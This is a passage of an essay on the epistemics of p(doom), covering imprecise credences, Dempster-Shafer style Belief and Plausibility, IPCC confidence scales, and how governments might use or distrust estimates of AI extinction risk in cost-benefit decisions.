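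His reason is that people hardly ever have only an explicit calculation to go on. An investor might also know that only a third of their past investments paid off. In the simplest version of his model, each estimate counts in proportion to 1/u², where u is the uncertainty (the standard deviation) attached to it. Suppose the investor's record suggests a value of $10, with an uncertainty of $20, and the calculation gives $50. If the calculation has an uncertainty of $2, the combined estimate is $49.60. If its uncertainty is $60, the combined estimate is only $14.

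One might object that Karnofsky's credence in the business was never really 50%, since his record was evidence about it all along. He accepts something close to this. He suspects that people who ask themselves what odds they would bet at consult one of their models of the world, not everything they believe. If he is right, an expert who arrives at a p(doom) this way may be reporting the result of one line of thought, which she should adjust up or down to account for the rest of what she knows.

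### A range instead of a point

Some philosophers conclude that thin evidence calls for a range of probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates their view with an example before arguing against it. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? On their view, it would be strange to insist on 54%, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more sensible. Thinking faster wouldn't help, because the evidence is too unspecific to support an exact figure.

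Isaac Levi, whom Elga quotes, says that an exact probability may be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. Critics make the same complaint about p(doom), but Levi doesn't object to subjective probability. The statistician Peter Walley holds that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence. Joyce represents a person's opinion as the set of all credence functions that the evidence doesn't exclude.

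The prices at which someone will bet can show a range of probabilities. The woman in the earlier example would pay at most £20 for a ticket worth £100 if there is a Mars landing, and at most £20 for a ticket worth £100 if there isn't. Buying the second ticket for £20 is equivalent to selling the first for £80, so she will sell the first only for £80 or more. Between £20 and £80 she prefers to do nothing, so her range for the landing is 20% to 80%.

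Ranges can also explain how people bet on Ellsberg's urns. Suppose someone's probability of drawing red from the second urn runs from 0% to 100%, and she judges every bet by the least favourable probability in her range, a rule that the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed. She will prefer the first urn whichever colour she bets on, a pattern that no single credence would produce.

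### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that ranges permit foolish betting. He imagines that you are offered two bets, one right after the other, on the same claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. You know about both bets in advance, care only about money, and will learn nothing about the rain in between.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
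| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

Refusing both bets is a mistake, because accepting both guarantees $5. Nobody with an exact credence would refuse both, because such a person expects to gain from A if their probability of rain is below 60% and from B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But suppose your credence is a range from 10% to 80%. A is worth taking at some probabilities in that range and not at others, so it seems that you may refuse it. The same is true of B. You may then refuse both, and so turn down a certain $5, without breaking any rule.

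A defender of ranges could tell people to bet according to the midpoint. The midpoint for toothpaste is 45%, so a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste would be worth exactly $45 to them. If an exact probability was arbitrary, an exact price seems just as bad. In a later list of corrections, Elga credits Moss with showing that the midpoint rule has a worse problem, which is that people who follow it may not bet like anyone with exact credences. Suppose one of three horses must win, and someone who knows nothing about them has a range of 0% to 100% for each. Under the midpoint rule, they would pay 50p for a £1 ticket on each horse, spending £1.50 to get £1 back.

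Another proposal is that refusing A narrows your range to 60% to 80%, after which you will accept B. But by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would make you confident of rain, although you know that your clothes don't affect the weather. A third proposal is that someone who has refused A must accept B, without any change of opinion. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B would bring her the same gains and losses whether or not someone had offered her A a minute earlier, so it is hard to see why the earlier offer should matter.

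He concludes that perfect rationality requires exact credences, but says that the same evidence may permit different ones. He therefore gives no reason to say 45% and not 46%. If he is right, someone must choose an exact number even when they have no reason to prefer it to nearby numbers.

Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at generous odds. Seidenfeld was sure that "cowards may be rational". Someone who refuses both bets at least keeps their money, whereas the victim of a Dutch book loses some.

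Others have tried to show that people with ranges needn't miss the $5. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that such people can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also denies that Elga has established his case. One simple strategy is for Sally to look ahead and, if she sees that she might refuse B, accept A to avoid refusing both. This works, but it makes her choice depend on which bet comes first.

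Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids Elga's conclusion by treating imprecise credence as a kind of vagueness. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but a man of seven feet is tall wherever we reasonably draw it. We might treat Sally's credence similarly. Whichever exact value we choose from 10% to 80%, she ought to accept at least one of the bets. So refusing both is definitely wrong, even though there may be no fact about which one she should accept. This seems the most attractive reply, because it keeps the range and still implies that Sally shouldn't give up the $5.

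*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes another objection to ranges, by White and Aron Vallinder, that people with imprecise credences can be unable to learn from evidence. Suppose someone is so ignorant that their range includes every probability strictly between 0% and 100%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies all the odds in the range by ten, but the range still includes everything between 0% and 100%. No amount of such evidence will narrow it. They could learn if they started with a range of 1% to 90%, which the same evidence would move to about 9% to 99%, but then somebody will ask why the range started at 1% and not at 2%.

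The width of a range is not a reliable measure of weight either. The woman by the river might narrow her range to 15–25% after reading the gauge, then widen it again when she learns that the gauge often sticks. Learning this adds to her evidence, so it increases the weight on Keynes's definition even though it widens her range.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes a different pair of figures, Belief and Plausibility, in his brief for CSET. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your Belief that it will land on a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because you can rule out only the two blank faces. From the three faces you have seen, you might estimate the probability at 1/3.

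Lohn uses Belief to mean the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility to mean 1 minus the Belief that the claim is false. The gap between them is ignorance. He writes an expert's opinion as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe and I is ignorance, and the three add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is then C, and its Plausibility is 1 − N. He calculates probability as C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out. The table also shows the probability when ignorance is split evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

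| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability (Lohn's formula) | Probability (ignorance split evenly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

On Lohn's formula, the first two experts would both give a p(doom) of 25%, although one claims to know everything relevant and thinks the evidence is three to one against catastrophe, while the other has almost no evidence either way. A minister given that figure would surely want to know which expert it came from.

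Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25%. The sceptics' opinion could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for catastrophe, but disagree about how strong the case against it was and how much they didn't know. Lohn doubts this happened, because the groups also gave different reasons. The concerned group thought it significant that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

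The third row of the table shows a flaw in the formula. It makes an expert with some evidence for catastrophe and none against it certain of catastrophe, however little evidence there is. Likewise, someone who had seen only the starred face of the die would have to be certain of rolling a star. Splitting the ignorance evenly avoids this, but it moves the second expert from 25% to almost 50%, and it relies on the principle of indifference. So an analyst who needs a single probability from a triplet has to decide separately how to treat the ignorance.

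### Two witnesses and two doctors

Lohn's method is most useful for combining evidence from people who may be unreliable. For example, Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. An unreliable witness here provides no information, so her accusation may still be true. If the witnesses are independent and there was only one killer, the possibilities are as follows.

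| Who is reliable | Chance | After Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both witnesses | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | impossible |
| Only Mrs Peacock, so Mustard did it | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Only Miss Scarlett, so Plum did it | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Neither, so it could be anyone | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.125 |

The witnesses can't both be right, so Dempster's rule discards the 0.6 as conflict and divides the other figures by the remaining 0.4. This gives a Belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and a Plausibility of 0.625. Yager's rule instead counts the 0.6 as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.2 and a Plausibility of 0.85.

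Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected to the way Dempster's rule discards conflicting evidence. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so the rule discards the other 99.99% of the combined weight and makes the tumour certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

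The rule makes the tumour certain because each doctor completely ruled out the other's diagnosis, and a defender can reply that the tumour really is all that is left. But if each doctor moves one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to ignorance, the same rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and the tumour only 1.5%. Most people could not notice so small a change in their own opinions.

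Estimates of AI risk are sensitive to similar choices. Lohn considers two hypothetical experts, one 15% confident of catastrophe and the other 20%, and asks what to do with the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Belief and Plausibility, Dempster | Belief and Plausibility, Yager |
|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | 32% and 100% | 32% and 100% |
| All evidence against catastrophe | 4.2% and 4.2% | 3% and 32% |
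| All evidence against, with each expert only 30% reliable | 7.8% and 58% | 7.6% and 59% |

The same two opinions can therefore produce a Belief in catastrophe of 32% or 3%. Both rules also assume the experts are independent. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling, which reduces the Belief in the last row to about 5%.

He admits that different methods can give strange and varied results. He also says that ministers should be as sceptical of these figures as of probabilities, since both try to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He advises ministers who ask how likely a catastrophe is to also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Those seem good questions even if no one calculates a triplet.

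### Second scales in use

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has long used separate scales for likelihood and confidence. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high", and depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. In 2021 the panel reported that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely warm the Earth by between 2°C and 5°C in the long run. It had high confidence in the lower figure but only medium confidence in the upper one. A 90% range alone would not have shown this difference, which matters to anyone worried about the worst cases.

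Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, recommends something similar for engineers and regulators. Lohn quotes his view that uncertainty should replace probability in the definition of risk. Aven still lets analysts state probabilities, but asks them to add a judgement of the "strength of knowledge" behind each one. Knowledge is weak if the analyst has made big simplifying assumptions, has little reliable data, or poorly understands the processes involved, or if experts disagree. The knowledge behind estimates of extinction from AI is weak by all four criteria, even when the person making them has thought hard.

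Neither scale turns confidence into a number, so nobody can feed it into a formula and get a falsely precise answer. But forecasters also can't score confidence the way they score probabilities. If an event that experts called "likely, with low confidence" doesn't happen, it isn't clear what they got wrong.

The search for Osama bin Laden, which Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser discuss in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), shows how a second figure can confuse people. In spring 2011, American officials debated whether he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and their estimates ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. President Obama found the discussion confusing and complained that the probabilities disguised uncertainty instead of giving him useful information.

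Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that for the decision itself, a range like this can always be condensed into a single figure. If Obama had trusted estimates of 40%, 60% and 95% equally, his own probability should have been 65%. Treating the disagreement as a reason to say 50% would have thrown information away. (Bin Laden was there, though this doesn't show that 95% was the right estimate.)

They think that statements of confidence are most useful when they show how far a probability might shift as new information comes in. Obama had to decide whether to act or to wait for better intelligence and risk bin Laden learning of the search and leaving. Waiting had some value if more surveillance could have moved the 65% to 20% or 95%, but hardly any if it could only have moved it to 63% or 67%.

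### Has the arbitrariness gone?

Adding a second figure corrects false precision, one of the faults that people call arbitrary. If the evidence supports anything from 2% to 20%, someone who gives that range no longer pretends that it supports exactly 10%. But a critic who asked them to justify the 10% can now ask them to justify both the 2% and the 20%. With Lohn's triplets, the critic can also question the reliability of the experts and the rule for combining their opinions.

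Savage described a version of this problem in 1954. Suppose someone is unsure of her probability and assigns a probability to each value it might have. She can average these into a single number and bet as if that had been her probability all along. If she is also unsure of the new probabilities, she needs a third set, and there is no obvious place to stop. Alexander dismisses such "meta-probabilities" as poorly defined outside toy examples. Some philosophers suggest blurring the endpoints of a range, which represents the uncertainty more faithfully but gives a listener even less information about where the range came from.

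The version that Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend has an advantage here, because we can test it later. Suppose two people put p(doom) at 10%. Grace expects to be between 9% and 11% in five years, whatever researchers find out. Henry thinks he could be down to 1% or up to 40% by then. To be coherent, his possible future credences must average 10%, so he must give the rise to 40% a probability of about 23%. If he expects them to average 25%, he should already be at 25%.

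In five years, we can see how much each of them has changed their estimate and why. If Grace has jumped to 30% because of an experiment she could easily have foreseen, she was wrong about how settled her opinion was, even though nobody can yet tell whether her 10% was too low. Henry's forecast might prove accurate and still leave us unsure about his 10%, but he has told his listeners what he thinks they could learn by waiting.

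## What may such a number do in a public decision?

Governments often have to act before anyone can tell whose number was better. How much support a number needs depends on how people use it. Suppose the woman by the river tells her neighbours that there is a 20% chance of a flood tonight. If she only wants them to know what she believes, she need only be sincere. Her husband, who says 5%, may want to use the two figures to find out what they disagree about, and then each of them must be able to give a reason for their figure. The town council might use her figure to rank a flood wall against repairs to the school roof, which makes sense only if somebody has estimated both dangers in a comparable way. If the mayor cites it when he orders people out of their homes, they can fairly ask for more than her word.

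### Saying where one stands

Alexander defends these probabilities in Astral Codex Ten. He points out that someone who names a probability for AI has weighed the arguments they know and ended up somewhere between "kind of likely" and "crazy", without claiming to be an expert.

Officials do this too. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer regulator, she described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this bewildered experts. They add that her figure was about a thousand times higher than they would accept from a techno-optimist, which puts their limit near 0.015%.

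They tell the story to show how little such numbers communicate. Most people, they say, lack the training to use very small or very large numbers in a decision, and sort them into categories such as "insignificantly small". An expert turns a vague fear into a figure, and the official turns the figure back into a vague fear. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer experts to leave out the number, as the Center for AI Safety did in its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. The statement asked the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. (They disagree with it, but admire its bluntness.)

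Khan's 15% seems to show that giving numbers is more useful than they acknowledge. If she had said only that she was an optimist, they would have assumed she more or less agreed with them. They learned from the number that she didn't. By contrast, someone who gave 1% and someone who gave 60% could both have signed the Statement on AI Risk without discovering how much they disagreed.

### Finding out what two people disagree about

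Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone, is one of the best-known critics of p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his complaint from X. He had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for the arrival of powerful AI at parties, and just as they seemed to be listening, they began to trade p(doom) instead. He compares its social role to that of an astrological sign. He also thinks that most people lack the practice in calibration needed to give a meaningful answer, and that forcing an intuition into a number may distort the intuition.

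His other two objections are that people with the same number may have very different models of the world, and that a useful probability of doom has to be conditional on what people do.

Suppose Irene and Jack both put p(doom) at 10%. Irene thinks the chance is 50% if AI companies carry on as they are and zero if governments step in, and she is 80% sure that governments will step in. Jack thinks the chance is 10% whatever governments do. Irene therefore has a strong reason to campaign for regulation and Jack has none, but a newspaper would print the same figure for both. Officials could also easily misuse Irene's figure by taking it as a sign that they needn't regulate, and she would then have to raise it to 50%.

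A reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, makes a similar point about asteroids. If everyone were certain that we would deflect any asteroid on course for Earth, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but we would still need to be ready to deflect one. Astronomers can avoid this problem by estimating the risk as if people did nothing. Forecasters can't do the same for AI, because AI wouldn't exist if people did nothing. They can't easily imagine AI without safety measures either, since companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Probabilities can still be useful here, though the reader concludes otherwise, because a minister choosing between two policies needs to compare the probability of extinction under each, and neither has to be a policy of doing nothing.

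Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think would be both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. This would have distinguished Irene from Jack at once. But one commenter on the post asked whose policy he meant, since a treaty, an American regulation and a change of heart among a few people at the leading companies are very different things. Another compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. No policy could have guaranteed that, though some would have made peace more likely.

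To say that a policy makes extinction less likely is still to make a claim about probability. A third commenter thought it would be "crazy" never to give an overall estimate of the risk that AI takes over, but added that the valuable estimates are mostly conditional on what precautions people take and how hard AI is to control. Yudkowsky asked for something similar.

Even a bare p(doom) can be useful at the start of a conversation. Suppose an interviewer knows that about two thirds of guests will answer between 10% and 90%, and the rest far outside that range. Learning which group a guest is in then gives the interviewer about 0.9 bits of information, slightly less than the one bit we learn from a fair coin toss. This isn't much, but it may be what the audience most needs to know. If one guest says 95% and another says 0.1%, the audience can see why the two disagree about nearly every policy,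 even if the first should have said 85%.

When an expert declines to give a number, the interviewer has to ask for reasons instead. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

### Ranking one risk against another

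The size of the number matters much more when somebody uses it to divide money between AI and pandemics. In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, Law objects that people call their p(doom) a rough heuristic when a critic asks where it came from, but put the same number into an expected-value calculation when nobody is challenging it. He says they should either treat it as a rough heuristic and keep it out of such calculations, or treat it as a serious input to policy and hold it to the standards for one.

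He compares the practice to that of companies that give precise probabilities to unprecedented market conditions because their spreadsheets have cells to fill. The statistician Philip Stark makes the same complaint about far more complex models in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (2022). Stark writes that many widely used models are elaborate ways to make up numbers, and that once people have a number, they tend to take it seriously without looking closely at the model.

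There is a way between Law's two options, however. Someone can put a rough number into a calculation if the result would be the same for every value they find believable. Take the estimate that titotal quotes for a catastrophic eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years, about 1 in 14,000. A person whose p(doom) for the same period lies somewhere between 1% and 20% can rank AI above Yellowstone without choosing a figure, because even 1% is 140 times as high. A person whose range goes down to one in a million can't. The first person still needs reasons for ruling out the very low values, but doesn't have to explain why the answer is 10% and not 12%. (A higher risk isn't automatically a better use of money, of course, since there may be little that anyone can do about it.)

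Law says that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk, used subjective probabilities to weigh AI against global health, biosecurity and the welfare of farm animals. The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, describes a less mechanical process. Open Philanthropy divides its money among several worldviews rather than giving everything to whatever has the highest expected value. Another funder, the Future Fund, made explicit calculations for only a minority of its grants, though one of its staff kept some standard figures for the main risks in mind.

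The same essay uses poker to discuss when explicit probabilities should guide action. A player who knows the rules and the deck will do better by calculating the probability of each hand that an opponent might hold. A player who has never heard of card games could also assign probabilities to whatever seems to be going on and choose the action with the highest expected value, but would be wiser to ask somebody what the rules are. The essay likens many forecasts about AI to the second player's calculations, and favours more work on how AI might develop before people attach probabilities to it.

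One reply, which the essay attributes to someone called Arden, is that we have to set priorities anyway and will do it by some fuzzy kind of expected-value reasoning, so we may as well make the probabilities explicit and push ourselves to think clearly. The Violet Hour likes this argument but says it works only for people who already have the important possibilities in view. Advice to calculate is useful to an experienced poker player, but it doesn't help a newcomer who doesn't know that the game is poker.

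### The president and the flying saucer

Governments also make decisions without explicit probabilities. Law points out that they pay for pandemic preparations without a headline probability for the next pandemic. An institution that doesn't know the odds can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap, reversible measures, decide in advance what level of harm will make it act, and ask for results before it spends more.

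Alexander believes that people who decide this way are relying on probabilities without admitting it. He argues for this with a story that Masrani quotes. NASA tells the president that a saucer-shaped craft about twenty metres across has just crossed the orbit of the moon and will land in the western United States within a day. The president replies that he has no model of the possible outcomes, so he can't say whether to put the military on alert, send linguists, or stop the Israelis from firing a missile at the craft.

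No real president would talk like this. He would probably put the military on alert, but he wouldn't alert the banana plantations. Alexander says the president would do this because he thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas, which is a probability judgement.

Masrani agrees that the president would act, but thinks he could do so without probabilities. On Masrani's account, the president thinks of several options and criticises them. He immediately rejects alerting the banana plantations, because it wouldn't accomplish anything. He then asks his advisers to criticise the remaining options, and keeps thinking of new ones and criticising them until one survives. An expected-value calculation can be one of the criticisms. Masrani thinks it is a good one in games such as Go, where the moves and the aim are clear and a computer can play any number of games.

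Masrani also thinks his method is better at producing new options. When a friend asked him whether to quit his job, Masrani asked whether the friend could go part-time, take a leave of absence or change something about the job, rather than comparing the expected values of staying and leaving. He says he reached his view of AI by the same method. He first decided to do nothing about it, but Yudkowsky, Alexander and others successfully criticised that decision, so he now favours spending time and money on the problem.

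Alerting the banana plantations would accomplish nothing, presumably because the aliens are unlikely to want bananas. The president's criticism therefore depends on judging some outcomes likelier than others, as Alexander said. But it doesn't depend on a number, and the president may have no idea whether the aliens are more likely to be missionaries or scientists. Masrani is therefore right that someone can decide sensibly without having a credence in everything.

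His method has more trouble with decisions about how much to spend. Suppose the president must choose between spending $10 billion and $100 billion on defences against the next saucer. Advisers can easily criticise the first sum as too small and the second as wasteful. To judge which criticism is better, the president needs some idea of how likely another saucer is, and "fairly unlikely" may not be precise enough.

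### What a state owes the people it burdens

Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government is in a different position because it can force people to obey. They say that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict what its citizens may do on the strength of a disputed belief, if someone could reasonably refuse to share it. An official who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and only the forecaster can provide that explanation.

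Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. Suppose a small company that depends on such models asks a minister why it has to stop using them. She answers that experts put the risk of extinction at 10%. The company asks why they chose that figure, and she answers that it is what they believe. That doesn't explain the figure, and her duty to explain it is stronger because the policy would burden the company but not most voters.

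Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply this standard to everything. They don't object to forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise, and they think companies may find them helpful in private decisions. Milder policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, don't need a forecast that would satisfy every reasonable person.

Taken literally, the principle would rule out much that governments ought to do. A reasonable resident could put the chance of a flood at 5% rather than the woman's 20%, and the mayor might still be right to clear the lowest street. But he could show the residents the river, the gauge readings and the record of past floods, so that they could see why he was worried even if they would have chosen a different number. A minister can do something similar by publishing the arguments about AI. She probably can't convince everyone with them, and the principle would be very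 demanding if it required her to.

Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on one side. They list several reasons why estimates of extinction risk may be too high and deliberately leave out reasons they may be too low. They justify this by saying that people use high estimates, not low ones, to argue for restrictions on freedom.

Readers of AI as Normal Technology objected that uncertainty is a problem for opponents of restrictions as well as supporters. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and one reader asked how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. The same reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high. Another reader added that restrictions might have enormous downsides, which their supporters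 seldom take into account.

A government that declines to restrict AI also makes a choice. If the risk is real, it falls on people who never agreed to it, just as a ban would burden companies that never agreed to it. So the principle that a state must justify itself to those it burdens seems to apply to both choices, at least when the state could prevent the harm.

### When "unknown" means "zero"

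In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses Tyler Cowen of arguing from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". Cowen had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that extinction from AI is a distant possibility like every other future one might imagine, and that we should take the plunge.

Alexander considers whether the conclusion would follow if extinction were only one of a hundred possible futures. This reasoning has the same problem as the principle of indifference. If an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching Earth, listing more harmless reasons for its visit would not make it any less dangerous.

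Alexander says that when the new coronavirus appeared, people reasoned as if anything without proof had a probability of zero. Nobody had yet studied whether the virus could spread from person to person, and some experts announced that there was "no evidence" that it could, then used this to argue against quarantines. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* makes an analogy to computer security, where a company would have reason to worry if none of its security engineers understood its system. This is a good answer to anyone who finds ignorance comforting, but security engineers already know that people will try to break in, and whether AI would pose a comparable threat is part of the dispute.

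None of this supports a high number. If Cowen can't infer safety from ignorance, nobody can use ignorance to justify the 33% that Alexander gave in that essay. Alexander accepts that anyone with a definite estimate needs a specific case for it. The same goes for tiny estimates. His older blog, Slate Star Codex, describes people who felt that even 1 in 10,000 overstated their worry about AI, and who wanted to say one in a million or less. Someone who says that is claiming to know a great deal about AI, though it may feel like a modest refusal to speculate.

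Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". But a government that had decided the risk was zero could adopt every one of those policies. A restriction that would be justified only if the risk were above 1% fails their test, whether the true risk is 0.001% or 20%. For such measures, their rule has the same effect as assuming a probability of zero. They could correctly answer that declining to act on an unjustified number is different from believing that the number is zero, but if the risk were 20%, the public would lack a justified restriction either way.

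### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the estimates he heard for the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. He observed that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

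Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights is about 0.025% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100,000, and about 22% if it is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, which is close to what one would expect from the engineers' figure.

The managers' estimate, which made it easier to carry on, was the one that most needed checking. Yet such an estimate gets the least scrutiny if only those who call for restrictions have to justify their probabilities. The higher estimate isn't always the better one, and AI differs from the shuttle, whose parts engineers could test and whose record soon showed whose estimate was closer.

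Choosing a figure between the two estimates wouldn't have helped NASA much either. Their average is about 1 in 200, and their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 3,200. Neither would have led anyone to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which engineers had warned might fail in cold weather. When two groups who know the same machine differ by a factor of a thousand, it makes sense to ask the more worried group for its reasons.

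### How high would the probability have to be?

A minister who can't tell which estimate to trust can work backwards from the price of a measure. Suppose the measure costs C and would remove a fraction f of the risk of some loss L. If p is the probability of the loss without the measure, the measure saves p × f × L on average. It pays for itself if this is more than C, which means that

p > C / (fL)

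The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose the measure would remove 5% of the risk and the loss would be $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The table applies the test to the median estimates from the 2022 tournament, which were 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | At 0.38% | At 3% |
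|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.2% | pays | pays |
| $100 billion | 2% | does not pay | pays |
| $1 trillion | 20% | does not pay | does not pay |

At 0.38% such a measure is worth up to $19 billion, and at 3% it is worth up to $150 billion. Both groups would approve a measure that cost less than $19 billion and reject one that cost more than $150 billion, so they would have to settle their disagreement only for measures in between. A rough p(doom) can properly be used in an expected-value calculation in this way. The minister can approve the first measure without knowing which estimate is right, provided that she has good reason to think the risk is above 0.2%.

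The other two inputs are also judgements. If each measure removed only 0.5% of the risk, every break-even probability in the table would be ten times as high. None of the three measures would then be worth its cost at the superforecasters' median probability, and only the cheapest would be at the experts'. Nobody has a record of past extinctions from which to estimate f, the share of the risk a given law would remove, so f may be harder to defend than p.

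It might even be negative. If restricting AI would make extinction more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, no value of p could justify the restriction, and a higher p would make it a worse idea. Two people could agree on 10% and still draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether a law would reduce the risk or increase it. On the other hand, the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would bring enough other benefits that their net cost, C, would be zero or less. Those policies would be worth adopting at any p as long as they didn't increase the risk.

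The figure for L leaves out the value of people's lives. If we valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the loss would be about 80 times as large, and the break-even probabilities would fall to about one-eightieth. The $1 trillion measure would then be worth its cost at any probability above roughly 0.25%, so both medians would support it. Some people also count everyone who might ever live. The loss can then be so large that any probability above zero justifies almost any measure, which doesn't help a minister with a limited budget choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

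Small probabilities can still deserve attention. One reader of AI as Normal Technology, who put the chance of extinction from AI at perhaps 1 in 10,000, said nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power station to have that chance of breaking. Under the table's assumptions, a measure would be worth up to $500 million at that probability.

The test also makes the government's case easier to dispute. Suppose the government proposes a ban that would cost $10 billion and says it is worthwhile because the risk is above 0.2% and the ban would remove 5% of that risk. A company that would have to close could argue that the risk is lower, that the ban would remove less of it, or that taxpayers should share a cost that would otherwise fall on a few firms. If the government had said only that experts put the risk at 10%, the company would have had much less to dispute.
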